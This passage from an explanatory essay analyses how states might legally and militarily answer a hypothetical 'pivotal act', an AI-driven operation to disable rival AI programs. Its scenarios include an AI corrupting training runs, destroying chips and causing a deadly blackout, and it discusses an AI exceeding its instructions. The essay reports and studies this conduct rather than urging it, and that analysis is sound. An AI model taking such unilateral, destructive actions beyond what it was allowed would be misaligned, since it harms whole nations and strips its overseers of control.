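# How states would retaliate against a unilateral AI operation to halt rival AI programs

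## What kind of operation is meant, and who might carry it out?

In a unilateral operation to halt rival AI programs, one company or government would use a very powerful AI system to disable other parties' AI development without their consent. Nobody has carried one out. The idea comes from writers on AI risk, some of whom think the first group to build such a system would have to stop everyone else to keep the world safe, while others think that plan is itself one of the dangers. The targeted chips, buildings and engineers would all be inside the borders of some country, and some of the likely countries have nuclear weapons. Their governments' response would depend on what the operator broke, how much of it, and whose orders the operator was following.

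### Chips and data centers

Developers train a modern AI model by using computers to repeatedly adjust billions of numbers inside it until its answers improve. Training the most capable models, known as frontier models, takes far more calculation than ordinary computers can supply, so developers use specialized chips. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design some. Analysts measure the world's stock of these chips in H100-equivalents, named after an Nvidia chip. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, put the total at 17.1 million and its growth at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip.

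Companies pack these chips into very large data centers. The largest is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites from satellite images and permits. Colossus 2 holds the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts, enough for a mid-sized city. Putting more computing power on one site helps developers train more capable models. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China.

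AI data centers give a saboteur large, fixed and visible targets. In September 2026 the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* accounted for an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. But destroying the five largest would leave most of the world's AI computing power intact. Together they hold about 4.9 million H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025, and the stock has grown a good deal since.

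Most of these chips aren't used for frontier AI either. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five developers with the most AI computing power had access to less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and the systems that select the posts and advertisements people see. An operator who disabled every AI chip in a country would shut down a lot of ordinary commerce along with the research.

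### The argument for stopping everyone else

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the founders of AI alignment, makes the best-known case for such an operation. Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their builders intend. Yudkowsky expects that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking, would kill everyone if its builders got the alignment wrong. He also expects many groups to build it, because GPUs are everywhere and researchers keep publishing better algorithms. He estimates that two years after the leader gains the ability to destroy the world, five other groups will have it. If all the powerful groups held back together, he argues, that would only postpone the problem, because weaker and weaker groups would gain the same ability. A careful leader who built only a weak, harmless system would also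 gain nothing, since a less careful rival would catch up some months later.

Yudkowsky concludes that the leader must use its AI for one very large task that prevents anyone else from building a fatal system. He calls this a pivotal act. His usual example is "burn all GPUs".

He says in the same passage that he would not want to do this, because an AI that had to hunt down every chip in the open world would be needlessly difficult to align. He picked the example as a "mild overestimate for the rough power level" that the real task would demand, partly so that he could tell indignant readers he did not advocate it. He rejects the particular act but still thinks an act of roughly that scale is needed. He adds that every known pivotal act lies outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that respectable politics is willing to discuss. He also denies that any act is both weak enough to be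 safe and strong enough to stop the next project.

"Pivotal act" has a stricter meaning than its common use. A forum post, *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, traces the term to a 2015 definition, under which pivotal acts are actions that "make a large positive difference a billion years later". By that standard, a pivotal act need not damage anything. One of the original examples is an AI that copies human researchers' minds into computers and runs them at high speed, so that they have decades to solve alignment. An attack that only sets rivals back three years is not pivotal, though according to the post, people often misuse the term this way. A commenter there allowed that a delay could qualify if somebody had a plan for using it and the delay was long enough to carry out the plan. A government that has just lost its data centers is unlikely to base its retaliation on whether the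 attack meets the definition.

### Critch's objections

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, laid out the argument in order to attack it. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he listed four ways in which an AI developer might forcibly shut down its competitors, where "forcibly" covers any violation, or threatened violation, of private property or of the norms of public communication:

- cyber sabotage, which destroys the competitors' data;
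- physical sabotage, which destroys their hardware without directly harming people;
- social sabotage, in which mass media campaigns get the competitors closed by legal means;
- threats, in which the developer demonstrates what it could do and then bargains.

These operations would look very different to a foreign government. Social sabotage resembles propaganda more than attack, and a threat gives the target a chance to respond before any damage is done. With cyber or physical sabotage, the government has already suffered a loss when it decides how to respond.

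Critch accepts that misaligned AGI could cause human extinction and that one of the other projects will probably build it if the world lets them continue. But he doesn't think it follows that the leading developer should attack them. He argues that a company will discover other surprising capabilities on its way to AGI, and can show them to influential outsiders who had not believed in them. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposed that several states and companies might each carry out part of the change, so that no single institution imposed it on the rest.

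One commenter thought Critch had misdescribed the dispute, because people who favor a pivotal act have considered governments but doubt that anyone can persuade them in time. That does seem to be the main disagreement, and Critch's argument does little to settle it. Critch had also sketched a worldwide defense network that would shut down rogue AI, and Yudkowsky asked what violence its builders would use against countries that refused to have their computers monitored. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" in order "to be frank about these things being scary". He has a point, since a joint scheme also ends in coercion if even one important country holds out. But a country resisting many governments would have fewer allies to help it retaliate than one resisting a single company.

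Critch's most relevant argument for predicting how states would behave is that merely intending such an operation does harm, even before it begins. A developer that plans to shut down the others enters a winner-takes-all contest with them, and each side takes more risks to stay ahead. The plan also leaks, for instance when employees change jobs. Rivals learn that somebody is prepared to invade their property, fear for their own physical safety in case the attack goes wrong, and hurry to "get there first" with a pivotal act of their own. Critch is reasoning about incentives and offers no data. But the argument extends fairly easily to governments, because they have intelligence services that can detect such a plan and armed forces that can act on the fear.

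It is hard to say how many people have this intention. Critch wrote in 2022 that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously advocated such acts, but that three leading AI companies, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to share the view. He thinks humanity should have the means to disable AI hardware in an emergency, such as "an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely", but he does not want AGI developers to be the ones who plan to build them.

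### Who could do it, and how completely

There are three kinds of operator to consider: a private company, a government, and a company with a government's backing.

The first of these would be far-fetched for most strategic weapons, but it may be the most likely for AI because companies own most of the hardware. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of the computing power in AI supercomputers rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. According to Stanford HAI, industry also produced more than 90% of the notable AI models of 2025. If a system able to carry out the operation appears soon, it will probably appear inside a company, whose managers may know what it can do before any official does.

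A government starts with less computing power of its own, but it has armed forces, spies, diplomats, and the authority to give companies orders. That authority makes the third kind of operator hard to define. Government backing can mean a direct order, money and intelligence, or only an official who hears of the plan and decides not to object. Foreign governments would see the same wrecked data centers in each case.

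Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. An operation by either might therefore run on another firm's machines, some of which are abroad. The Emirati company G42, for example, owns a site in the United Arab Emirates that OpenAI is to use. This could lead to disputes over which country is the home state, meaning the state from whose territory a private operator acts. Most of the chips that an American company would need to disable to stop all its rivals are in the United States. Disabling those is primarily a problem for American police and courts, and foreign retaliation concerns the rest.

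How much the operation disables matters at least as much as who carries it out. A complete operation permanently ends every rival program and leaves no state able to respond, while a partial one disables only some programs, or disables them temporarily, and leaves the target states able to respond. Yudkowsky's argument requires something close to a complete operation, which he warns would be difficult to practice: "You don't get 1000 failed tries at burning all GPUs", because people will notice. If a first attempt at a complete operation only half works, it is in effect a partial one, and the target states can still respond.

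Even if the operation destroyed every chip, the effect might not last. The central objection in *We should think about the pivotal act again*, a later forum post, is that people whose GPUs have burned can build new ones. The world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, so about two thirds of what existed at the end of that year was less than a year old. At that rate the industry could replace a loss of 60% in about eleven months. It would now need less time, since the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI reported in October 2026. A country that could not buy chips from abroad would wait much longer. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main domestic supplier, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. The eleven-month estimate also assumes that the operator leaves the chip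 factories alone and does not strike again.

An operation could destroy every AI chip in a country and leave its missiles intact. To rule out retaliation, the operator would also have to disable the country's armed forces, which is a far larger undertaking than the phrase "burn all GPUs" describes. Forum writers disagree about whether governments would submit to an operator that looked strong enough, and a 2025 proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter one another from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such projects. Both the disagreement and the proposal presuppose that the target can still act.

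### States A, B and C

In a hypothetical case, an operator in State A disables 60% of the AI chips in each of States B and C. B has nuclear weapons, and its ally C does not. The operation is partial, and both governments keep their armed forces.

The letters stand for no particular countries, but real figures give a sense of scale. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China through 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about two million. Sixty percent of that would be about 1.2 million, fewer than Colossus 2 now holds.

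The example has three variants, which differ in the harm done:

1. The operator silently corrupts training runs in B and C. The affected chips keep running and nothing physical breaks, but the models that come out are defective.
2. The operator destroys the hardware. Nobody is hurt.
3. The operation causes a power failure, and people die in it.

Variant 1 fits Critch's category of cyber sabotage, although he wrote of destroying data, and corrupted data may go unnoticed for longer. It also resembles a later version of Yudkowsky's example, in which the GPUs survive but can no longer train AI. *We should think about the pivotal act again* gives that version from memory. Variant 2 is physical sabotage that goes as planned. Variant 3 may follow when an operator interferes with sites that draw as much power as a city. Its deaths are indirect, and Critch put the word "directly" in brackets when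 he described sabotage that harms no humans.

In each variant, the operator may be a private company in A or A's government. A company with A's backing falls between the two, and how closely it resembles a government operator depends on what A's officials knew, paid for or ordered.

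## Would the operation count as an act of war?

A government that found its AI data centers wrecked would probably call it an act of war, but the phrase is now mostly political. War used to be a legal condition that states entered by declaring it, and an act of war was an injury that gave a state cause to do so. Since 1945, the United Nations Charter has replaced that concept with two narrower questions: whether one state used force against another, and whether that force was grave enough to be an armed attack. A state that uses force without a legal justification breaks the Charter, but the victim may respond with force only if it has suffered an armed attack or, on most views, is about to suffer one.

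Nobody would rule on either question before the victim had to act. The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, hears a case only when both sides have accepted its jurisdiction, and it usually takes years. The Security Council can move faster, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and China, can veto a resolution. So each government classifies the attack for itself. *Cyberspace and the Jus ad Bellum* (Schmitt and Pakkam, 2024), a survey of states' positions on cyber operations and the law on resort to force, notes that governments have some latitude in interpreting the rules as long as they do so in good faith. The law therefore affects how State B can justify its response and how many other governments will accept it, but doesn't determine what B will do.

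### Force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The ban applies only to states, so it covers an attack by a private company only if a state is legally responsible for the company's actions. For now, the operator is A's government. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. The right is also collective, so a victim can ask other states to fight alongside it.

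In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force, identified by their "scale and effects", are armed attacks. A brief exchange of fire across a border might involve force without being an armed attack. The Court found that the United States had used force by arming and training the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, but not by simply giving them money.

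The Court wasn't thinking about computers. After a wave of cyberattacks on Estonia in 2007, the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research center in Tallinn, asked a group of legal experts to work out how the existing law applied to cyber operations. Their *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) binds nobody, but governments lean on it when they write their own positions. Its rules on sovereignty (Rule 4), intervention (Rule 66), force (Rules 68 and 69) and self-defense (Rule 71) describe increasingly serious wrongs:

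| Class of operation | Test | Strongest lawful response by the victim |
|---|---|---|
| Violation of sovereignty | Disputed; physical damage or loss of function on another state's territory is the usual case | Countermeasures, if sovereignty is a binding rule |
| Prohibited intervention | Coercion in a matter that the victim is entitled to decide for itself | Countermeasures |
| Use of force | Scale and effects comparable to those of conventional force | Countermeasures; in the US view, force |
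| Armed attack | The gravest uses of force | Necessary and proportionate force |

However the operation is classified, the victim may protest, expel diplomats or take other unfriendly but lawful steps, which lawyers call retorsion. A countermeasure is a step that would be illegal if the other side hadn't broken the law first. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. The victim may aim a countermeasure only at the responsible state, must keep it proportionate to the injury, and must drop it once that state complies. The victim may not use force, and it must act to restore lawful conduct, not to punish.

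### Where governments disagree

The United States draws no distinction between a use of force and an armed attack. In its view, any unlawful use of force can trigger the right of self-defense, though the response must still be necessary and proportionate. Schmitt and Pakkam found no other state that has publicly taken this view of cyber operations, and they call it an outlier. If the operation took down American data centers, the US government could claim a right to use force at a lower threshold than most other governments could. The states targeted by an American operation could also cite this doctrine against the United States.

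The American position is more permissive on operations below the level of force. Brian Egan, then the State Department's chief lawyer, said in 2016 that remote cyber operations on devices in another country were not unlawful in themselves, especially when they had little or no effect. Visek (2024) writes in *International Law and Cyberspace* that Egan also thought some operations short of force could be illegal. Britain has denied since 2018 that sovereignty is a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. The Dutch government calls sovereignty a fundamental principle of international law and derives the bans on force and intervention from it, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*.

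Every state that has addressed force in cyberspace judges an operation by its consequences, and they widely agree that serious injury or extensive destruction is enough. They disagree about operations that break nothing. France is the only state to have said outright that economic damage alone can amount to an armed attack. The Netherlands says it can't rule out that a cyber operation with very serious financial effects is a use of force, but that states have not agreed to call such an operation an armed attack if it causes no deaths or destruction. Norway and Denmark have said that an attack on a country's financial system might be force. Schmitt and Pakkam list ten states, including Germany, Australia, Singapore and Iran, that count a loss of function as damage, which matters for AI chips because a disabled chip can look intact.

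China, an obvious target for an American operation, has been much less specific. It accepts that the Charter's principles apply in cyberspace, but EU Cyber Direct, a European project on cyber diplomacy, describes it as reluctant to spell out how. In July 2026, its delegate told the first full meeting of a permanent UN forum on the security of information technology (*Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026) that the taboo on cyber warfare had been "blatantly breached". The delegate urged all countries to oppose aggression by cyber means and asked for a new treaty based on a Russian proposal, but gave no test for force or armed attack. Without a published threshold, China can more easily choose one after an operation.

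Other speakers at the meeting disagreed more. Cuba's delegate said that a cyber action is not an armed attack, because it lacks the physical characteristics of one. Ukraine's delegate said that the right of self-defense applies whatever means the attacker uses. Russia, Iran and Cuba wanted new binding rules, while South Korea, Israel and Ukraine thought existing law was enough. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, found the same split throughout the UN talks of 2021 to 2025.

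Still, the number of published positions keeps growing. Thailand, New Zealand and South Korea issued new or revised ones in mid-2025, and the EU (2026) counts more than 100 states that have published a position alone or as part of a group. Many of them belong to the African Union, whose 55 members adopted a common position in 2024. That position accepts the scale-and-effects test and calls for case-by-case judgment, which leaves much room for argument about an unprecedented attack.

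### Variant 1: corrupted training runs

Variant 1 is the hardest to classify, because nothing physical breaks. For cases like it, the Tallinn experts drew on a list of factors that Michael Schmitt, the editor of the manual, had first worked out in the late 1990s. The factors are meant to predict how governments would judge an operation, and only severity can settle the matter alone. Applied to variant 1, they come out roughly like this:

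- *Severity.* Nobody is hurt and nothing is broken, though the lost models may be worth a great deal.
- *Immediacy.* The damage may come to light only months later, when the developer tests the model.
- *Directness.* The corruption leads straight to a bad model, but any harm to the nation lies several steps further on.
- *Invasiveness.* This is high, since developers guard their training systems closely.
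- *Measurability.* B can put a price on the wasted computing time. It can only guess what the models would have been worth.
- *Military character.* This depends on whether B's armed forces were going to use the models.
- *State involvement.* A's government ran the operation, so this counts fully against it.
- *Presumptive legality.* States generally treat espionage and economic pressure as lawful unless a particular rule forbids them, and A would say that spoiling a rival's product is more like these than like bombing.

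On balance, the operation seems to fall short of a use of force. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the American law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen considered almost the same case, a US operation to sabotage the data that China uses to develop AI, and asked whether it would be lawful. They concluded that corrupting the data was unlikely to be a use of force. Buchan (2026) takes a broader view of force in *Artificial Intelligence and the Prohibition on the Use of Force*. He thinks an operation that modifies or deletes data can qualify, and he reports growing support among states for counting non-physical harm when its effects are comparable to those of a conventional attack.

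Corn and Jensen are probably right about one spoiled training run, but they were considering "carefully crafted precision tools". Ruining most of the frontier training in two countries would go well beyond that. B could also assess the incidents together. The Tallinn experts, France, Singapore and NATO all accept that a series of related cyber operations by the same actor can amount to an armed attack even if no single operation does.

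Even if variant 1 isn't force, it may be unlawful as an intervention. That requires coercion over something the victim is entitled to decide for itself. Whether to develop AI seems to be such a decision. It is less clear whether secret sabotage coerces anyone, since B can't give in to pressure it doesn't know about. Corn and Jensen would look at the saboteur's intent: it may be coercion if the aim was to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China. By that standard, an operation designed to end B's AI development is a much clearer case than one designed to slow it down. France's published position also favors B. According to CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, digital interference that harms the country's economic system may violate the rule against intervention. New Zealand's delegate told the UN in July 2026 that states still haven't settled when a cyber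 operation becomes coercive.

If the operation was unlawful but not an armed attack, B may protest, impose sanctions and take countermeasures. B could, for example, corrupt A's training runs in return to press A to stop. A's own argument that silent corruption isn't force would help B justify this. C may be less able to respond in the same way and might want B's help. Because both states are victims, this wouldn't raise the disputed question of whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures for another, which was one of the subjects of New Zealand's 2025 revision.

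### Hundreds of billions of dollars and no damage

If the models that B lost would have been worth hundreds of billions of dollars, the case for calling the operation an armed attack would rest mainly on France's position, which counts "considerable physical or economic damage". Schmitt and Pakkam report that officials in other countries have privately expressed the same concern about a devastating attack on the national economy, and that no state has ruled out treating one as an armed attack.

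The case against starts with the fact that states adopting the Charter understood force to exclude economic pressure, however painful. Export controls on chips also hold back a rival's AI program, sometimes severely, and governments don't treat them as armed attacks. CCDCOE's *Scenario 17* makes the general point that political and economic coercion can harm a state's national security without being force. B would reply that an export control withholds something from B, while the operator broke into B's systems and ruined something B already had. That difference is real, but it is better evidence that the operation was unlawful than that it was an armed attack.

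The lawyers who would count economic harm require it to be very severe. Yoram Dinstein, an Israeli authority on the law of war, doubted that purely financial losses would be enough, but thought the case would be clearer if the victim's whole economic infrastructure were close to collapse. Terry Gill and Kinga Tibori-Szabó would require a prolonged loss of the state's essential functions that the state can't easily reverse. A $300 billion loss would be 1.5% of annual output in a $20 trillion economy, about the size of China's. That would be severe, but the state would continue to function.

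B would probably have a better argument if it focused on how the models were used. If its air defenses, banks or power companies depended on them, it could point to essential services that stopped working. But if the models were still in training, B would have lost only something it hoped to have. A government may care more about the future of a strategic technology than about a few ruined buildings, but the existing tests give more weight to physical damage. Under present law, then, the loss of a very valuable program with no physical damage would probably not be an armed attack. France could argue otherwise without contradicting itself, and so could a government like China's that has not committed to a position.

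### Variant 2: destroyed hardware

Variant 2 is much easier to classify. The Tallinn experts' commentary, which *Elements of Use of Force* quotes, classes acts that "physically damage or destroy objects" as uses of force. Harold Koh, Egan's predecessor at the State Department, said that the United States also counts a cyberattack as force if it does the same physical damage as a bomb or a missile. The fact that companies own most of the chips wouldn't help A. In a 2020 declaration, Iran's armed forces expressly included privately owned infrastructure, and the general test is based on damage to the victim state's objects, without requiring that the government own them.

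Whether the operation is also an armed attack depends on its scale. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, malware that broke centrifuges at an Iranian uranium-enrichment plant and came to light in 2010. Many lawyers consider it a use of force, and some of the Tallinn experts thought it amounted to an armed attack. Yet Corn and Jensen point out that no state has claimed it was even a use of force. The reason may be that governments set a higher threshold than scholars do, or only that Iran saw no advantage in a claim that would have drawn attention to its losses and raised expectations of a military reply.

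The operation would do far more damage than Stuxnet. The 1.2 million H100-class chips suggested earlier for a country with China's stock would cost $30 billion at $25,000 each. B would also lose a good deal of ordinary commercial computing. Few lawyers would hesitate to call it an armed attack if A's air force did the same damage by bombing empty buildings at night, and most governments say they would compare a cyber operation with its conventional equivalent. A could answer that nobody was hurt and that the chips are replaceable. Those points bear on the operation's gravity, but probably not enough to keep it from counting as an armed attack. Cuba would have to reject that conclusion if it kept to its stated view.

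So in variant 2, B could probably use force in self-defense. The force must be necessary, meaning that nothing milder would stop the attack or prevent the next one, and B may use only as much as that requires. It may not bomb A as punishment. If the operation took ten minutes and is over, A will argue that B has nothing left to defend against. But B can buy or build new chips, so A has to be ready to strike again if it wants the program to stay halted. B's lawyers would cite A's reasons for the operation as evidence that it will.

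States largely agree that a victim may answer a cyber operation with conventional weapons if the other conditions are met. Poland's government reasons that a cyber reply might achieve nothing against an attacker that doesn't depend much on computers. An operator with a very powerful AI depends on computers completely, but its AI may be able to defeat any cyberattack that B attempts. B could then argue that only missiles would work, and use the requirement of necessity, which usually restrains the use of force, as part of its case for launching them.

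C has the same right to defend itself as B but may not have the means. In the *Nicaragua* case, the Court held that other states may use force to help a victim only if the victim declares that it has suffered an armed attack and asks for their help. C could ask B. B wouldn't need a request to defend itself, but defending an ally as well would strengthen its case.

### Variant 3: deaths in a power failure

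The examples governments give of cyber force are mostly disasters that kill people. The Congressional Research Service's *Use of Force in Cyberspace* (2024) lists some of the US government's, including opening a dam to cause a flood and interfering with air traffic control so that planes crash. New Zealand's example of an armed attack is disabling the cooling of a nuclear reactor, with serious damage and loss of life. A power failure that killed a large number of people would clearly be similar to these. B would then have the same right to use necessary and proportionate force as in variant 2, and other countries would sympathize with it far more.

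The first of A's two remaining arguments would be that its operation caused the deaths too indirectly. The American test is whether an operation "proximately" results in death, which leaves some room for this argument. If a patient died in hospital two days into the blackout because a backup generator failed, A's lawyers would blame the generator. Australia's test is broader, since it counts indirect consequences that the attacker intended or could reasonably have expected. Given how much power the sites draw, A would struggle to claim that nobody foresaw trouble on the grid.

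A could also say that its AI had gone beyond its instructions. Buchan's article is about this problem, which he calls "unintended engagements". He sees little doubt that a state has broken Article 2(4) when it means to use force and the intended damage follows directly. Lawyers have paid less attention to whether the ban also covers unintended damage, because with bombs and shells the intention is usually obvious. The defense seems weak here, at least on force, because A deliberately attacked B's infrastructure and only the extent of the damage was a surprise. The defense might be stronger on gravity. If three people died, A could call this a tragic accident on the scale of a border skirmish, though B would still have the argument from variant 2 if the operation also destroyed the hardware.

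The timing would make this worse, because B's government would choose its response in the first days, based on early and possibly exaggerated death tolls. It can take weeks to establish how many people died because of a blackout.

### Could the operator claim self-defense?

A would probably justify striking first by saying that B's AI program was about to become a mortal danger. Most states accept that a country may use force before it is attacked if an armed attack is imminent, but they disagree about what "imminent" means.

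The older standard comes from a dispute that began in 1837, when British forces crossed into American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, the US secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defense must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Most of the Tallinn experts found this unworkable for cyberattacks, which can arrive without warning. They preferred to ask whether the attacker is clearly committed to an armed attack and whether the victim is about to lose its last chance of an effective defense. Australia has endorsed this test and the United States presumably would. The African Union's members call anticipatory self-defense "controversial" and lean toward rejecting it.

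Both standards require somebody to be planning an armed attack, and A would have difficulty meeting that requirement. If the danger is that B will use its AI against A, then A must show that B is committed to doing so, and training a powerful model doesn't show that any more than building a tank factory would. Corn and Jensen thought it extremely unlikely that China's AI development could qualify as an imminent armed attack on the United States. Their judgment could change if, for example, A intercepted an order to use the finished system to disable A's armed forces. The danger could instead be that B, with no hostile intention, will lose control of what it builds, which is what Yudkowsky has in mind. Self-defense doesn't fit such an accident, because there is no attacker.

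Advocates of sabotage have sometimes used wording that makes the legal problem clearer. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), who proposed MAIM, write that a state's bid for AI dominance would meet with "preventive sabotage by rivals". France expressly rejects preventive self-defense, meaning force against a threat that is not yet imminent, and Brazil and Germany have given similar warnings. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, write instead of states that "preemptively sabotage" projects they see as imminent threats to their survival. That is closer to the language of the law, but a threat to survival still isn't an armed attack. Both works are mainly about what rival states are likely to do, and legality may not have much influence on that. Sabotage that stayed below the level of force, as in variant 1, also wouldn't need to be justified as self-defense.

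The closest precedent is Israel's bombing of Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in June 1981. Israel said it was defending itself against a future Iraqi bomb, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487 as a clear violation of the Charter. The Council recognized Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and said Iraq was entitled to redress. A could point out that the Council relied partly on Iraq's acceptance of international inspections, and that no comparable inspectors visit B's data centers. But the Council also called on Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection, an awkward parallel for A, which would have used an AI more powerful than any it was trying to stop. The resolution imposed no sanctions. Israel suffered diplomatically but destroyed the reactor, and a state considering a similar operation might find that result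 acceptable.

### The plea of necessity

Necessity suits the operator's reasoning better because it doesn't require an attacker. Under Article 25 of the International Law Commission's articles, a state can excuse an unlawful act if it was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The act must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states it harms or of the international community. A state can't plead necessity if it contributed to the situation. The Commission's example is Britain's decision in 1967 to bomb the *Torrey Canyon*, a wrecked tanker that was spilling oil off the English coast.

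A would argue that rival AI threatened everyone, including the people of B and C. If that were true, the requirement to weigh the interests on each side would favor A, since B's interest in its AI program wouldn't outweigh the survival of its population. The requirement that the peril be imminent might not defeat A's argument either. In the *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997), about a dam project on the Danube, the International Court of Justice said that a distant peril can count as imminent if it is certain and inevitable. Yudkowsky thinks the peril from AI is close to that, but many other researchers don't. The Court also expected a state to establish its peril with evidence available at the time, and it found that Hungary, which had abandoned its part of the project, had not done so.

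The remaining conditions are harder for A to meet. The operation has to be the only way to avert the danger, and B would say A should have tried alternatives such as the regulation and joint action Critch proposes. A would have to show that these had failed or that there was no time for them. For the second argument, it could cite the commenters who doubted that anyone could persuade governments in time. A also must not have contributed to the situation, but it took part in the race, got to the front, and very likely gave B a reason to hurry. An operator that had stayed out of the race would have a better claim but would lack the AI needed to carry out the operation.

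Necessity is also harder to plead when the operation involves force, because under Article 26 of the same articles no plea can excuse a breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't set it aside even by agreement. The Commission counts the ban on aggression among these norms. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers every unlawful use of force or only the more serious kinds, but the hardware destruction in variant 2 would be hard to present as minor. Necessity is therefore most useful to A in variant 1, where A's breach is least serious. Even if the plea succeeds, A may still have to pay for the damage.

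The operator could still be morally right. If rival AI really were about to kill everyone, few people would put compliance with Article 26 first. But B's government presumably doesn't believe this about its own program, or it would have stopped it. It would see the plea as an excuse from a competitor that had just gained a great advantage.

### NATO's Article 5

If C belongs to NATO, Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty commits its allies to treat an armed attack on it as an attack on all of them. The article rests on the right of collective self-defense in the Charter. Each ally must assist with "such action as it deems necessary", which may be armed force, money, equipment or technical help, so the article doesn't automatically commit them to war. The allies have invoked it once, after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

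NATO has avoided setting a threshold for when a cyberattack counts as an armed attack. Its leaders said at Vilnius in 2023 that a single cyber operation or a series of them could reach that level, and that the alliance would decide case by case whether to invoke Article 5. NATO's military doctrine suggests considering how severe the effects are, whether they are reversible, how directly the operation caused them, and whether they interfere with critical infrastructure. By these criteria, variant 3 is a strong case and variant 1 a weak one. But the North Atlantic Council makes the decision, and all allies must agree, so the answer would also depend on how much each government feared A.

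The answer would also depend on which state A was. If A were China and B the United States, NATO's strongest member would itself be a victim and would probably press the others to act. If A were the United States and C a European ally that had lost 60% of its AI chips, C could ask the Council to invoke Article 5, but the decision would need American consent.

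## What if a private company did it?

If a company in State A halted the AI programs of States B and C on its own initiative, it would not breach the UN Charter's ban on force, which binds only states. B could treat the company's managers as criminals. To hold A's government responsible, B would have to show a link between that government and the operation. B's lawful response would depend on the kind of link.

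### When a government answers for its company

Under Article 8 of the International Law Commission (2001) articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what private people do on its instructions or under its direction or control. An order from A's president to the company would clearly be enough to make A responsible. Lawyers have argued for decades about how much control is enough without an order.

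The International Court of Justice set a strict standard in the *Nicaragua* case. The United States supported the contras, but the Court wouldn't treat everything they did as an American act. It required that the United States have "effective control" over the particular operations in which the wrongs occurred. According to the Commission's commentary, "a general situation of dependence and support" is not enough.

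In 1999 the appeals judges of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected that standard as too demanding for organized armed groups. In the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, they required only "overall control", which a state has if it helps plan and supervise the group's military operations as well as financing and equipping it. The Commission replied that the tribunal was trying an individual, not deciding whether a state was responsible. The International Court applied the effective control standard again in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia.

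The difference between the two tests matters most when a government backs the company. Suppose A's intelligence agency helped pay for the model and draw up a list of foreign data centers, but the company's managers alone chose the day and gave the order. A would probably be responsible under the looser test, if a court was willing to treat an AI company like an armed group, but probably not under the stricter one. An ordinary contract to supply models to A's armed forces wouldn't meet either test.

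A can also become responsible afterwards, under Article 11, if it "acknowledges and adopts" the company's conduct as its own. The leading example is the seizure of the US embassy in Tehran in November 1979. The International Court did not treat the militants' initial attack as an act of the Iranian state, though it blamed Iran for failing to protect the embassy. The occupation became Iran's act once Ayatollah Khomeini had approved it and the authorities kept the hostages there. A would not become responsible merely because one of its ministers said he was pleased with the operation, but it might if its government knowingly left the company's AI running inside B's systems.

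Even if A had no part in the operation and condemned it, A might still be at fault for letting it happen. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and 44 sailors died. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court held Albania responsible without establishing who had laid the mines, because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. A state has a duty "not to allow knowingly its territory to be used" to violate other states' rights. The Tallinn experts and the French government think this duty extends to cyber operations, while Israel doubts that it binds states there.

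B would have difficulty proving that A knew, because a company can plan in private and the operation might take ten minutes. But Critch expects such plans to leak, and A's officials may have heard about them. After the incidents of 2026, A could hardly claim to be surprised that a company's AI might enter foreign networks, though being aware of that general risk is much less than knowing about a particular plan.

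Failing to prevent the operation would be a lesser wrong than ordering it. B could demand compensation from A and take countermeasures, but the failure wouldn't turn the company's attack into A's armed attack. B would need another legal argument for using force on A's territory.

### Force on A's territory

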